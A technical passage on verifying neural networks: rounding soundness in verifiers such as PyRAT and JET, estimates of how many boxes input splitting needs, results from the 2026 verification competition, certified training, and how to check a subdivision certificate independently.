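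Murray's certifier is more than ten times faster than GPUPoly. It verifies more images on four of the five classifiers and almost as many on the fifth. The comparison favours his method somewhat, because three of the classifiers come from earlier work on the same kind of certificate, which trained them to keep L small. His machine-checked proofs cover the theory but not the certifier he ran, which is a separate Python program. The theory also excludes activations such as tanh, which introduce their own rounding errors when computed in floating point.

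### Exact fractions and safety margins

A verifier can avoid rounding by computing its bounds with exact fractions. The certificate then applies to the network as defined by its stored weights and evaluated in exact arithmetic, but it does not cover the program that runs the network in floating point. All the false certificates that Murray found came from a certifier that works this way.

Computing every bound this way is also slow, because the fractions gain digits with every layer. Murray's certifier needs an upper limit on how much each weight matrix can stretch a vector, and computing this with exact fractions was too slow for large networks. He replaced the fractions with 64-bit arithmetic that tracks its own rounding error. The new version is orders of magnitude faster, and he proves that it never underestimates the limit.

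A safety margin requires no special arithmetic. The verifier tightens the claim to m(x) ≥ τ for a small positive τ, as it can for exact zeros. The method relies on the rounding errors of the verifier and the program together staying below τ, and the result is a guarantee only if this has been proved. A common value such as 10⁻⁶ is plausible for a small network with moderate weights, but it is too small for f, which has a rounding error of 1 at x = 1.

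### What PyRAT claims

The verifier PyRAT can round outward. Lemesle, Lehmann and Le Gall (2024) state in *Neural Network Verification with PyRAT* that it is sound with respect to real arithmetic because it picks the most pessimistic rounding for each operation. They add that this mode works only on CPUs and that users can turn it off for a faster analysis.

The developers' claims about floating-point soundness have been less consistent in the competition reports. In *The Fourth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2023)* (2023), they limit the claim to CPUs. In *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025), they claim "floating-point soundness" without that limit, although the same entry ran partly on graphics processors (GPUs). In the 2026 report by Ladner and colleagues, the claim again covers only CPUs.

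Tsao and Talbot (2026) explain in *Towards Continuous Constraint Programming for Sound Neural Network Verification* that the guarantee does not extend to the GPU version because it runs on PyTorch, a machine learning library that does not let a program choose the rounding direction. This contradicts the 2025 wording but agrees with PyRAT's own paper. The limitation comes from PyTorch rather than the GPU, since other software can control rounding on GPUs.

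Even on a CPU, PyRAT's soundness claim applies to real arithmetic. The result of Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity implies that its bounds may exclude the output of a program that adds in a different order. To get a guarantee about the program, a user has to add a bound on its rounding errors.

### JET

Tsao and Talbot presented a verifier named JET at a workshop in July 2026. It combines outward rounding with input splitting and runs on CPUs and GPUs. JET is a constraint solver, so it treats each neuron's value as an unknown in an interval and each step of the network as an equation. It adds the negation of the property being verified as a constraint, so any solution is a counterexample.

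Its interval operators follow the usual rules, with ↓ for rounding down and ↑ for rounding up:

- [a, b] + [c, d] = [↓(a + c), ↑(b + d)]
- [a, b] − [c, d] = [↓(a − d), ↑(b − c)]
- [a, b] × [c, d] runs from the smallest of ac, ad, bc and bd, rounded down, to the largest, rounded up.
- max([a, b], [c, d]) = [max(a, c), max(b, d)], which needs no rounding.

Division by an interval that contains zero returns [−∞, ∞]. If a number is too large for the format, one end of its interval becomes infinite, so the enclosure stays valid.

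JET also uses each equation backwards. From x = y + z, it can narrow the interval for y to its intersection with x − z. It can therefore use the property to narrow the inputs, which a forward pass cannot do. For the example network on [−1, 1] and the claim N(x) ≥ −0.01, a counterexample must have N ≤ −0.01. Let a = ReLU(x+1) and b = ReLU(x). Since ReLU(x−1) is zero, b = (a − N)/2, so b is at least 0.005. Then x is also at least 0.005, which raises the lower bound on a to 1.005. Repeating the calculation gives b ≥ 0.5075, then b ≥ 0.75875. The eighth round requires b to be above 1, which is impossible because x is at most 1. This proves the claim without splitting, while plain forward intervals need 17 boxes.

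When this is not enough, JET splits the input box. Tsao and Talbot distinguish three kinds of box:

- In a solution box, every point is a solution and therefore a counterexample.
- A boundary box contains both solutions and other points.
- An unknown box has shrunk to the width limit, 10⁻⁶ in their tests, without yielding either a counterexample or a proof that none exists.

The search takes the newest waiting box and narrows its intervals. If an interval becomes empty, the box contains no counterexample and JET discards it. Otherwise JET tests the midpoint. If the midpoint is a counterexample, JET records the box as a boundary box and stops. If it isn't, JET halves the box along its widest input, unless every side is already at most 10⁻⁶ wide, in which case it sets the box aside as unknown. If the search ends with no counterexample and no unknown boxes, the property is proved. If it finds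 no counterexample but some boxes are unknown, JET answers "unknown", and the user can try again with a smaller width limit. JET does not look for solution boxes, because one counterexample is enough.

#### The test on SAT-ReLU

Tsao and Talbot compared JET with four other verifiers on SAT-ReLU, a benchmark for finding errors in verifiers. It contains 100 instances, half with a counterexample and half without. They selected nine and allowed five minutes for each. They switched off the attacks that many tools use to find counterexamples, so that the answers would come from the solving methods themselves. The three smallest instances gave these results:

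| Tool | Small 1 | Small 2 | Small 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| α,β-CROWN, CPU | proved | undecided | proved |
| α,β-CROWN, GPU | proved | undecided | undecided |
| PyRAT, CPU | timeout | proved | timeout |
| PyRAT, GPU | proved | proved | proved |
| NeuralSAT, CPU and GPU | refuted | proved | refuted |
| Marabou, CPU | refuted | timeout | refuted |
| JET, CPU and GPU | refuted | timeout | refuted |

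The first and third instances have counterexamples, so "proved" is a wrong answer in those columns. α,β-CROWN gave three wrong answers, two on a CPU and one on a GPU. PyRAT gave two, both on a GPU, where its developers make no guarantee. α,β-CROWN, PyRAT and JET ran out of time on all six larger instances. NeuralSAT solved five of these and stopped with an error on the other, while Marabou found counterexamples for four.

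Tsao and Talbot attribute the wrong answers to rounding, which is consistent with α,β-CROWN giving different answers to the third instance on a CPU and a GPU. But they do not report a run at higher precision, so a programming error or the handling of borderline inequalities could also be the cause. The CPU version of PyRAT timed out on both instances that the GPU version got wrong, so the two versions cannot be compared there. With its attacks switched on, α,β-CROWN made no errors on this benchmark in the 2025 competition. An attack can prevent a false proof by finding a counterexample before the bounding method runs, but it does not make the bounds more reliable.

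JET gave no wrong answers, but it solved only two of the nine instances, both by finding counterexamples. Because it proved no properties, the test gives no direct evidence about the soundness of its proofs, which depends on the interval operators and the correctness of the code. Tsao and Talbot call JET's performance competitive, which is hard to reconcile with its seven timeouts. They do not give solving times within the five-minute limit. PyRAT with sound rounding on a CPU solved only one instance, which they attribute to frequent switching between rounding modes.

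They also tested Gurobi, a solver for mixed-integer programs that several verifiers use to settle difficult cases. On a system of six equations with sines and cosines, IBEX, a solver with outward rounding, computed intervals guaranteed to contain a solution, and three of Gurobi's six values lay outside them. The gaps were at most about 3 × 10⁻¹⁴, far too small to affect most properties. By default, though, Gurobi accepts solutions that violate a constraint by up to 10⁻⁶, so a verifier that relies on it for a proof has to check the resulting bound separately.

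JET is slow partly because it breaks every equation into steps with three variables, which turns a layer of 100 neurons with 100 inputs into about 20,000 constraints. Its plain intervals also lose the dependencies between neurons. Tsao and Talbot plan to use a more compact decomposition and bounds that track these dependencies.

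## Estimating how many boxes a proof will need

The proof that halving terminates also gives an upper limit on the number of boxes the loop can produce. This limit grows exponentially with the number of inputs, so a proof that takes a second with two inputs could take decades with five. Most real proofs need far fewer boxes, and a short trial run can give a rough estimate of how many.

### The worst-case count

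Let μ be the smallest margin on the region, and suppose that every enclosure is at most C times as wide as the longest edge of its box. By the termination proof, every box narrower than μ/C then passes. If the region is a cube with edges of length D, about DC/μ such boxes fit along each edge. With d inputs, the proof therefore needs at most about

(DC/μ)ᵈ

boxes. For D = 1, C = 100 and μ = 0.1, there are 1,000 boxes along each edge, which makes 10⁶ boxes for two inputs and 10¹⁵ for five. A computer that bounds a million boxes per second would finish the first proof in one second and the second in about 32 years.

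Halving μ, or doubling C or D, multiplies the limit by 2ᵈ, which is 4 for two inputs and 32 for five. The number of parameters does not appear in the formula, but a larger network takes longer to bound on each box, and its depth and weights can increase C.

For the example network and the claim N(x) ≥ −0.01, the limit is 800 boxes, but the loop needed only 9 leaves.

### Undecided boxes cluster around the minimum

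The formula assumes that the margin could be as small as μ everywhere. We can improve the estimate by restricting where undecided boxes can be. An undecided box of width w has a lower bound below zero and an enclosure at most Cw wide, so it lies entirely in the part of the region where the margin is below Cw.

Suppose the minimum is at the centre of a unit cube, and let r be the distance from it, measured as the largest difference in any coordinate. With C = 100 and μ = 0.1 as before, this is the largest number of boxes that can be undecided at any one width:

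| Margin at distance r | Undecided boxes along each edge | Two inputs | Five inputs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 everywhere | 1,000 | 10⁶ | 10¹⁵ |
| 0.1 + r² | 316 | 10⁵ | 3 × 10¹² |
| 0.1 + r | 167 | 28,000 | 1.3 × 10¹¹ |

If the margin is μ + qr², the number of undecided boxes peaks at w = 2μ/C, where it can reach (C/√(qμ))ᵈ, and this peak grows without limit as μ shrinks. Researchers in interval optimisation call this the cluster problem, because an optimiser may spend most of its time on tiny boxes around a minimum it has already found.

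If the margin is μ + gr, at most (2C/g)ᵈ boxes of any given width are undecided, however small μ is. A smaller μ therefore only adds more levels of halving. This is why tightening the claim about the example network from −0.01 to −0.005 added only one leaf.

Bounds whose excess width falls with the square of the box width also stop a cluster of undecided boxes from growing. The mean-value form has this property for smooth activations. Suppose the excess is cw² for a box of width w, and the margin at distance r from the minimum is μ + qr². Then only boxes within about w√(c/q) of the minimum can remain undecided, so their number stays roughly constant as w shrinks, though it is still exponential in the input dimension d.

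A ReLU network is piecewise linear, so its margin rises linearly close to an isolated minimum. But if training has fitted the network to a smooth function, the margin looks quadratic until the boxes are about as small as the linear pieces. Symbolic and linear bounds become exact on boxes within one piece, so a cluster can stop growing once the boxes are that small.

The early runs on ACAS Xu, the collision avoidance networks with five inputs, show that a run can need far fewer boxes than the worst case. When Wang and colleagues used ReluVal to map where one property fails, they obtained 262,144 pieces. This is 2¹⁸, the number of leaves after 18 halvings in every branch, or an average of fewer than four halvings per input. The hardest ReluVal run mentioned earlier, with 621,592 subproblems, corresponds to a grid with about 14 intervals per input, compared with 1,000 in the illustration above.

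### Deep networks and NP-completeness

A network with only one input can still need an enormous number of boxes. Take g(x) = 2N(x) − 1, where N is the example network. On [−1, 1] this equals 1 − 2|x|, and its values fill [−1, 1] again, so we can apply g repeatedly. Applying it k times gives a network with 3k hidden neurons whose graph zigzags between −1 and 1, with 2ᵏ⁻¹ peaks. Its output never exceeds 1, but a proof by plain intervals that it stays below 1.01 needs at least 2ᵏ⁻² leaves when k ≥ 2.

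To see why, let [a, b] be the interval that enters the last copy of g. The bound passes only if

b − 2·ReLU(a) + ReLU(b − 1) < 0.005.

If a leaf contains a peak of the function that enters the last copy, b is at least 1, so a must be above 0.49. The leaf then cannot contain a second peak, because the function drops to −1 between peaks. The function has 2ᵏ⁻² peaks, and each needs its own leaf. For k = 42, the network has 126 hidden neurons and the proof needs at least 2⁴⁰ leaves, or about 10¹².

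The box-count formula allows for this through C, which is 8ᵏ for this network.

The box-count formula describes only one method, but verifying network properties is NP-complete, which is evidence that no method avoids exponential growth on all networks. The NP-completeness proof translates the logic problem 3-SAT into a network property. A 3-SAT formula is a list of clauses such as "a or b or not c", and the problem is to find truth values that satisfy every clause.

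SAT-ReLU, the competition benchmark with known answers, contains 100 such translations. As Ladner and colleagues describe it, a formula with v variables and c clauses becomes a network with v inputs between 0 and 1 and one hidden layer of c + 2v neurons. The following construction has the same size:

- The clause "a or b or not c" becomes the neuron ReLU(c − a − b). For inputs of 0 and 1, it is 1 if the clause is false and 0 if it is true. The first output is 1 minus the sum of these neurons, so it reaches 1 only if every clause is true.
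- Each variable x gets two neurons, ReLU(x) and ReLU(2x − 1). Their difference is the smaller of x and 1 − x, which is zero only at 0 and 1. The second output adds up these differences, so requiring it to be at most 0 forces every input to be 0 or 1.

A fast, complete verifier for all ReLU networks could therefore be used to solve 3-SAT quickly. No such verifier exists unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt. This holds whatever the verifier splits and however it computes its bounds.

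Even so, typical problems are not necessarily hard. The benchmark's formulas have up to 100 variables, which allow 2¹⁰⁰ (about 10³⁰) combinations of truth values. Four of the 13 tools in the 2026 competition still solved all 100 instances, with an average time limit of about 100 seconds per instance.

### Splitting inputs or splitting neurons

The number of boxes in input splitting depends on the number of inputs, the looseness of the bounds and the smallest margin. In neuron splitting, the size of the search tree depends mainly on the number of unstable neurons. With U unstable neurons, the tree has at most 2ᵁ leaves, even if the smallest margin is zero.

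The two limits are equal when U = d·log₂(DC/μ). If DC/μ is 1,000, the logarithm is about 10, so each input counts as about ten unstable neurons. The five inputs of the ACAS Xu networks then count as about 50. These networks have 300 neurons, so input splitting looks better if most of them are unstable. A small colour image has 3,072 inputs, which count as about 30,000 unstable neurons. A small perturbation of the image often leaves far fewer neurons unstable, which favours neuron splitting.

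Both limits are pessimistic, and few inputs help neuron splitting too. In a network with one hidden layer, the kinks of n neurons are n hyperplanes, which divide a d-dimensional input space into at most

1 + n + n(n−1)/2 + … + (n choose d)

regions. For 50 neurons and five inputs, that is about 2.4 million, compared with 2⁵⁰ ≈ 10¹⁵ combinations of active and inactive neurons. To benefit, a verifier has to recognise the combinations that no input produces.

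Swisa and Katz (2025), in *Learning to Split*, give a small example with inputs x₁ in [−1, 1] and x₂ in [0, 1] and output ReLU(x₁ − x₂) − ReLU(2x₁). If the verifier first assumes that the neuron with input 2x₁ is inactive, then x₁ ≤ 0, so x₁ − x₂ ≤ 0 and the other neuron is inactive as well. Swisa and Katz say that splitting first on the neuron with input x₁ − x₂ never settles the other, but it does in the active case, where x₁ ≥ x₂ ≥ 0 and so both neurons are active. Either order leaves three of the four combinations of active and inactive neurons.

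Results on ACAS Xu allow a rough comparison between splitting on neurons and splitting on inputs. Swisa and Katz ran Marabou, a solver that splits on neurons, with a limit of one hour per query. Their learned rule for choosing neurons solved more queries than Marabou's built-in rules, so the built-in rules left some undecided after an hour. In the 2026 competition, PyRAT, which can split the inputs of small networks, solved all 186 ACAS Xu instances with a limit of 116 seconds. Part of the difference is due to hardware, since PyRAT used a graphics processor and Marabou ran on machines with a single CPU and 2 GB of memory.

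Another benchmark shows how unstable neurons affect the difficulty of a proof. It uses ReluSplitter, which rewrites a network so that stable neurons become unstable without changing the function. The two best tools solved all 120 instances, some of which use original networks. PyRAT solved 94, and SuperSimple, which never splits, solved 52.

### How verifiers fared with few and many inputs in 2026

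The competition covered networks with between 1 and over a million inputs. This table shows some of its benchmarks and how many instances the best tool solved, counting both proofs and counterexamples:

| Benchmark | Inputs | Parameters | Instances | Solved by the best tool |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TLL Verify Bench, lattice networks | 2 | 17,000 to 67 million | 32 | 32 |
| Cersyve, safety certificates for controllers | 2 to 6 | 1,000 to 4,000 | 12 | 12 |
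| LinearizeNN, aircraft taxiing | 4 | 203,000 | 60 | 60 |
| ACAS Xu | 5 | 13,000 | 186 | 186 |
| cGAN, image generators | 5 | 500,000 to 68 million | 21 | 20 |
| LSNC-ReLU, Lyapunov stability | 6 | 275 | 80 | 80 |
| safeNLP, sentence classifiers | 30 | 4,000 | 1,080 | 1,080 |
| Traffic signs | 2,700 to 12,000 | 0.9 to 1.7 million | 45 | 36 |
| CIFAR-100 images | 3,072 | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 200 | 160 |
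| TinyImageNet images | 9,408 | 3.6 million | 200 | 178 |

On the six benchmarks with at most six inputs, α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck each solved 390 of 391 instances. On the three image benchmarks, α,β-CROWN solved 373 of 445 and Vibecheck solved 358. (Vibecheck's developers wrote it in two months, using the coding assistant Claude Code.)

The networks with two inputs and up to 67 million parameters show most clearly that size matters less than the number of inputs. Five tools solved all 32 instances, although one of them, SobolBox, relies on sampling, which cannot prove a bound. These networks are also easier than their size suggests, because many of their weights are zero and their structure suits fast algorithms.

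The gap between networks with few inputs and those with many partly reflects how the benchmark designers chose the instances. For CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet, they removed properties that plain CROWN could already prove. For the traffic-sign networks, which have weights of only +1 and −1 in most layers, no tool proved any property, and all 36 solved instances were solved by finding counterexamples.

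A problem with few inputs can still be hard for some verifiers. The LSNC-ReLU network has only 275 parameters and six inputs, but PyRAT, with a time limit averaging about 27 seconds per instance, proved none of the 68 properties that α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck proved. The properties concern a Lyapunov function on thin rings between two of its levels, so small margins may be one reason PyRAT failed.

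A proof can also need few boxes when the network has many inputs. VGGNet-16 has 150,528 inputs and 138 million parameters, and α,β-CROWN proved all 18 of its properties. Some of these properties let only one pixel vary, so the number of inputs that vary matters more than the total number. On a malware benchmark with about 4,000 inputs, SuperSimple solved 149 of 150 instances without splitting.

The overall scores mostly reflect performance across these different kinds of networks. Each of the 24 benchmarks in the main track contributes up to 100 points. α,β-CROWN scored 2,344.0, Vibecheck 2,278.6 and PyRAT 1,813.6. α,β-CROWN solved 3,164 of the 3,373 instances, or 94 percent.

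### Agate and the limits of plain intervals

Agate, which David Shriver developed without institutional support, shows how much can be proved with only plain intervals and input splitting. It runs an attack in parallel with the interval search, and both normally run on a graphics processor.

SuperSimple makes a useful contrast because it takes the opposite approach, with tight linear bounds and no splitting. The table counts proofs only:

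| Benchmark | Inputs | Most proofs by any tool | Agate | SuperSimple |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TLL Verify Bench | 2 | 20 | 6 | 0 |
| LinearizeNN | 4 | 59 | 0 | 14 |
| ACAS Xu | 5 | 139 | 85 | 54 |
| safeNLP | 30 | 418 | 162 | 161 |
| CORA, image classifiers | 784 or 3,072 | 25 | 0 | 21 |
| Malware | about 4,000 | 121 | 0 | 120 |

On ACAS Xu, splitting with loose bounds proved more than a single pass with tight bounds. The two approaches were about equal with 30 inputs, and Agate proved nothing with hundreds or thousands of inputs. It also failed on LinearizeNN, even though those networks have only four inputs. They combine an image generator with a controller and include convolutions and a vision transformer, so plain intervals probably become very loose by the output.

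Agate was also slow where it succeeded. It proved only 3 of the first 45 ACAS Xu instances, taking 38, 51 and 97 seconds. PyRAT, which tracks dependencies with zonotopes, proved each of the three in about 1.2 seconds on the same type of machine.

Agate's last place is a poor measure of its proofs. On ACAS Xu it lost 6,900 points for 46 invalid results, while the best tools found 47 valid counterexamples. If all 46 were genuine counterexamples that the output bug spoiled, Agate would have earned 1,310 of the 1,860 available points without the bug.

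The bug in the output may not explain every penalty. On ml4acopf, a power grid benchmark, Agate received 15 penalties, and α,β-CROWN had proved 62 of the 69 properties. If those proofs are correct, at most 7 properties can have a counterexample, so at least 8 of Agate's claims were false. Shriver also mentions that Agate could not yet read strict inequalities, which may have contributed.

### What faster hardware and tighter bounds change

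A graphics processor can bound many boxes at once. Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026), in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, put the limit of the library underlying α,β-CROWN at hundreds of thousands of subproblems per batch. Suppose one processor bounds 100,000 boxes in the time another needs for one. By the worst-case formula, the faster processor can handle 316 times as many boxes along each edge in the same time for two inputs, 10 times as many for five, and 1.004 times as many for 3,072. With thousands of inputs, the speedup therefore barely changes which proofs are possible.

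Memory limits the size of these batches. A single layer with 4,096 inputs and 262,144 neurons has about 4 GB of weights in 32-bit arithmetic. Vorobyov and Ilyushin tested two ways of using a second graphics processor. Splitting the calculation between the two processors cut peak memory on each from 26.8 to 13.5 GB for a wide, shallow network. But their version falls back on plain intervals inside the parts it splits, which shifted the bounds by more than 700 on a six-layer network. The other method, storing the weights in pieces and reassembling each layer when needed, left the bounds identical and cut peak memory by 34 to 39 percent on wide networks. During branch and bound, the adjustable slopes for each neuron used the most memory, more than the weights or the boxes.

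Tighter bounds reduce C, and the benefit grows with the number of inputs. Making C ten times smaller divides the worst-case count by 100 for two inputs and by 100,000 for five. With five inputs, a bound that much tighter would be worth using even if it took 1,000 times as long per box. The number of inputs is still in the exponent, though, and the gain stops once the enclosures are exact.

### Cutting planes

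A cutting plane, or cut, is an extra linear inequality that tightens the bounds without excluding any counterexample. *Scalable Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-bound Inferred Cutting Planes* (Zhou, Brix and colleagues, 2024) derives cuts from finished branches of a neuron-splitting tree. Its method, BICCOS, is part of α,β-CROWN.

It gives each unstable neuron a variable z that is 1 if the neuron is active and 0 if it is inactive. The linear bounds allow values in between. Suppose the verifier has proved the property for all inputs at which neurons 1 and 3 are both inactive. Every counterexample must then have at least one of them active, so

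z₁ + z₃ ≥ 1.

This cut alone does not help in the same tree, because the other branch of the first split already has z₁ = 1, which satisfies the inequality. BICCOS therefore tries to repeat the proof with fewer assumptions. If the proof still works assuming only that neuron 3 is inactive, the cut becomes z₃ = 1, and the verifier can skip every case where neuron 3 is inactive. BICCOS also grows several small trees at the start, because a cut found in one is valid in all of them.

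Zhou and colleagues counted how many properties the verifier proved with and without these cuts. The last column excludes properties known to be false:

| Benchmark | Without cuts | With BICCOS | Upper limit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Oval22, small image networks | 20 | 26 | 27 |
| CIFAR-100 | 119 | 125 | 168 |
| TinyImageNet | 135 | 140 | 157 |

On the small networks, the default version of BICCOS can also add cuts from a general optimisation solver, and it proved all but one of the properties that might be true. On the two larger benchmarks, it closed only 12 and 23 percent of the gap. In the 2026 competition, α,β-CROWN proved 127 and 139 properties on benchmarks with the same names. The remaining gap had hardly changed, although the hardware and possibly the images were different.

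### Training networks to have small interval bounds

A developer who can still train the network can make it easier to verify. Certified training adds a penalty for wide interval bounds around each training example. This pushes training towards weights that give a smaller C and neurons that are stable on the whole box. MTL-IBP, for example, combines an interval-based loss with the loss on inputs that an attack has found.

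Konstantin Kaulen trained six image classifiers this way for the 2026 competition. He then ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images for each, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. "Certified" is the share of images that the network classifies correctly and for which the verifier proved that no allowed perturbation changes the label:

| Images and largest pixel change | Network | Accuracy | Certified | Timed out |
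| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | standard | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | wide | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | standard | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | wide | 57.74% | 34.60% | 1.32% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | standard | 41.21% | 27.81% | 2.36% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | wide | 41.89% | 28.35% | 4.01% |

The verifier settled 95 percent of the 60,000 cases, so the training makes proofs possible for networks with thousands of inputs. The training also lowers accuracy. The CIFAR-10 networks trained for the larger perturbation had few timeouts but were about 27 percentage points less accurate than the others. For the smaller perturbation, widening the network raised its accuracy by less than two points and more than doubled the timeouts.

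The remaining cases are very hard. Kaulen built a benchmark of 60 instances from these networks, including 18 that had timed out. α,β-CROWN solved 38 of the 60, PyRAT solved 16, and neither Agate nor SuperSimple proved any.

### Estimating the size of a tree from a trial run

The constant C is usually far too pessimistic to predict the length of a real run. Random paths through the splitting tree give a better estimate, which Donald Knuth proposed in 1975 for search programs in general:

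1. Start with the whole region and compute its enclosure.
2. If the box does not pass, cut it as the verifier would and choose one half by tossing a fair coin.
3. Repeat until a box passes. If this took t cuts, record the number 2ᵗ.
4. Average the recorded numbers over many paths.

The average of the recorded values estimates the number of leaves. A path reaches a particular leaf at depth t with probability 2⁻ᵗ, and the value recorded there is 2ᵗ, so each leaf adds exactly 1 to the expected value. The method requires a splitting rule that depends only on the current box, and a depth limit in case a path never ends.

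For the claim N(x) ≥ −0.01, the leaves lie at depths 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8 and 8, so the estimate has an expected value of 9, the correct number of leaves. But half of all paths end after one cut and give an estimate of 2, while only one in 128 reaches depth 8 and gives 256. A sample of ten paths has a 92 percent chance of missing the deepest leaves. An estimate from few paths is therefore usually too low, especially if the undecided boxes form a small cluster.

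The number of undecided boxes at each depth is a second check. If it doubles with every level, the bounds are failing on almost every box and the run is unlikely to finish. If it levels off, the search is narrowing to a few difficult regions, and each further level adds about the same number of boxes.

### When to try subdivision

These steps apply to one property on one region:

1. Run an attack. If it finds a counterexample, no proof exists. Otherwise the smallest margin it found is an upper limit on μ, and a value very close to zero calls for one of the methods for exact zeros.
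2. Compute one enclosure with linear bounds. If it proves the property, no splitting is necessary.
3. Count the inputs that vary on the region, leaving out those in which the margin is monotone.
4. With up to about six such inputs, split the input box, even if the network has millions of parameters. Use symbolic or linear bounds unless the network is shallow.
5. With between about seven and a few dozen, estimate the size of the tree from random paths, and split the inputs only if several times that number of boxes would fit the time available.
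6. With hundreds or more, do not split the inputs. Try neuron splitting, which is most promising if only a few dozen neurons are unstable. If that fails too, choose a smaller region or retrain the network with interval bounds.

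## Checking a certificate produced by someone else

A search for a certificate can take hours and depends on a large program, but the recipient does not have to repeat the search or trust that program. The soundness proof requires only that every enclosure is valid and that the leaves cover the box, and a short independent program can check both. This program bounds only the L leaves, whereas the search bounds 2L − 1 boxes to produce them. The certificate is usually small enough to share. With five inputs, each leaf has ten endpoints, so even the 262,144 pieces of ReluVal's ACAS Xu map would fit in about 21 MB.

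### A checking procedure

1. Identify the exact network file, input box, inequality and arithmetic.
2. Confirm that the leaves cover the box without gaps.
3. Recompute the bound on every leaf with independent code that rounds outward.
4. List every region the proof excludes and every tolerance it uses, and decide whether the claim allows for them.

A file name does not identify a network, because retraining can change the weights without changing the file name. The record should include a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from the file's contents, which the checker compares with the hash of the deployed file. The query does not identify the network either. Roy and colleagues explain that a VNN-LIB 2.0 query names no model file. The user supplies the file when starting the verifier, so the same query fits any network of the right shape. Roy and colleagues also stress recording the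 ONNX and VNN-LIB versions, which users sometimes omit.

The verified file may contain more than the deployed network. The networks in the LinearizeNN benchmark, for example, have added layers that copy the inputs to the output and apply a linear formula, because the older query language could not express the property being verified. A checker has to confirm that such layers encode the property correctly and that the remaining weights match the deployed ones.

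If the claim is about the running program, the record must also include the number format and either the order of operations or a rounding-error bound that holds for every order. When the order varies between runs, *No Soundness in the Real World* requires the property to hold for every output with a nonzero chance of occurring.

To check coverage for a network with one input, we sort the leaves and confirm that each starts exactly where the previous one ends. With several inputs, the simplest record is the splitting tree, which lists the input and position of every cut. The checker applies the cuts to the original box and confirms that they produce the recorded leaves. If it has only a list of leaves, it can rebuild a tree by finding a cut that crosses no leaf, dividing the leaves between the two sides, and repeating on each side. Such a cut always exists if the leaves came from repeated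 cutting in two. Comparing the total volume of the leaves with that of the box is not enough, because an overlap can offset a gap of the same size.

The checker does not need to use the same bounding method as the search. If the search used linear bounds, the record can include the slope it chose for each unstable neuron on each leaf. Every slope between 0 and 1 is valid, so the checker can recompute the bounds from the recorded slopes without repeating the optimisation. A checker that uses only plain intervals can split a leaf further until its own bound passes. In both cases, the checker must not share a bounding library with the original verifier, because any bug in the library would then affect both.

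The last step is to check every box that was closed without a bound. Abandoned leaves and holes around an equilibrium remain unproved. If an input was fixed by monotonicity, its slope interval must be checked. Results reused from an earlier run need that run's proof. In *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts*, Elsaleh, Davis and colleagues (2026) make the verifier Marabou up to 1.9 times faster by reusing combinations of active and inactive neurons that an earlier run ruled out. They prove that this is valid if the network is the same and the new query has no inputs or violating outputs that the old one lacked. By the same rule, a certificate for a box also covers any smaller box inside it, but not a retrained network.

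### The nine-leaf certificate

The certificate that the example network satisfies N(x) ≥ −0.01 on [−1, 1] has nine leaves, with endpoints −1, 0, 1/2, 3/4, 7/8, 15/16, 31/32, 63/64, 127/128 and 1. This program checks it:

```
position = −1
for each leaf [a, b], from left to right:
    require a = position
    lo = lower bound on N over [a, b], rounded down
    require lo ≥ −0.01
    position = b
require position = 1
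```

The first eight leaves have a lower bound of 0, and the last has a lower bound of −1/128, or about −0.0078. These are all above −0.01, so the certificate passes. Because −0.01 has no exact binary form, the program should round it up before comparing.

To see what a missing leaf can hide, we add a neuron to the network:

M(x) = N(x) − 2·ReLU(x − 127/128).

M equals N up to x = 127/128, so the first eight leaves have the same bounds as before. But M(1) = −1/64, or about −0.0156, so the claim M(x) ≥ −0.01 is false. If the record lacks the ninth leaf and the program lacks its last line, the false claim passes. With the ninth leaf included, the lower bound on that leaf is −3/128, which is below −0.01, so the check fails. The incomplete record looks better than the complete one, because all its bounds are 0 and it covers 99.6 percent of the box. Random tests would probably also miss the failure,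 since M violates the claim only for x above 0.998125, or about one input in 1,067.

A tolerance can hide the same gap. If the program treats endpoints as equal when they differ by less than 0.01, it accepts 127/128 as 1. A tolerance on the bounds can also let a false claim about N pass. If the program accepts any lower bound that falls short by at most 0.01, the nine leaves pass for the claim N(x) ≥ 0.002, because −0.0078 is above 0.002 − 0.01 = −0.008. The claim is false because N is 0 at both ends of the box.

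### Telling a certificate from an estimate

A tool can report "unsat" without having a proof. SobolBox, for example, bases that answer on outputs it found by sampling and optimisation. The network can produce all of these outputs, so their range lies inside the true range, whereas an enclosure contains the true range. For the example network, the true range is [0, 1]. Sampling the four points ±0.25 and ±0.75 gives [0.25, 0.75], and plain interval arithmetic gives [−2, 2]. Only an enclosure can prove a bound, so SobolBox's "unsat" answers are unsound, as its developer acknowledges.

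In the results that Ladner and colleagues report, SobolBox found 10 counterexamples on the 21 cGAN instances and received two penalties, while the best tools found 12. SobolBox therefore probably reported as proved the two properties whose counterexamples it missed. On ACAS Xu, it reported 115 properties as proved without a penalty, and each counted as a proof in the scoring.

Conformal methods also use sampling. They run the network on random inputs and derive a range that will contain the output for another random input with, say, 99.9 percent probability. This guarantee applies only to inputs from the same distribution, and it allows some outputs to fall outside the range. For example, the network M satisfies M(x) ≥ −0.01 with a probability of just over 99.9 percent when x is uniformly random in [−1, 1], but fails at x = 1. NNV and its Python successor n2v, both from Vanderbilt University,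 offer conformal methods as well as proofs, and NNV uses the conformal methods for larger networks.

To tell a certificate from an estimate, a user can ask what the tool computed for the inputs it did not run. In a certificate, each of those inputs lies in a leaf of the subdivision, and the leaf's enclosure bounds the network's output there. A number of samples or a confidence level indicates that the result is an estimate.

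### Planted counterexamples

Most verifiers do not produce a record that a user can check, so researchers test the verifiers instead. This is difficult because the right answer for many hard instances is unknown. In the 2023 competition, Marabou reported that it had proved every property in a benchmark of vision transformers. These results later turned out to be unsound because of problems with an external solver, but no competing tool had found a counterexample to any of the properties.

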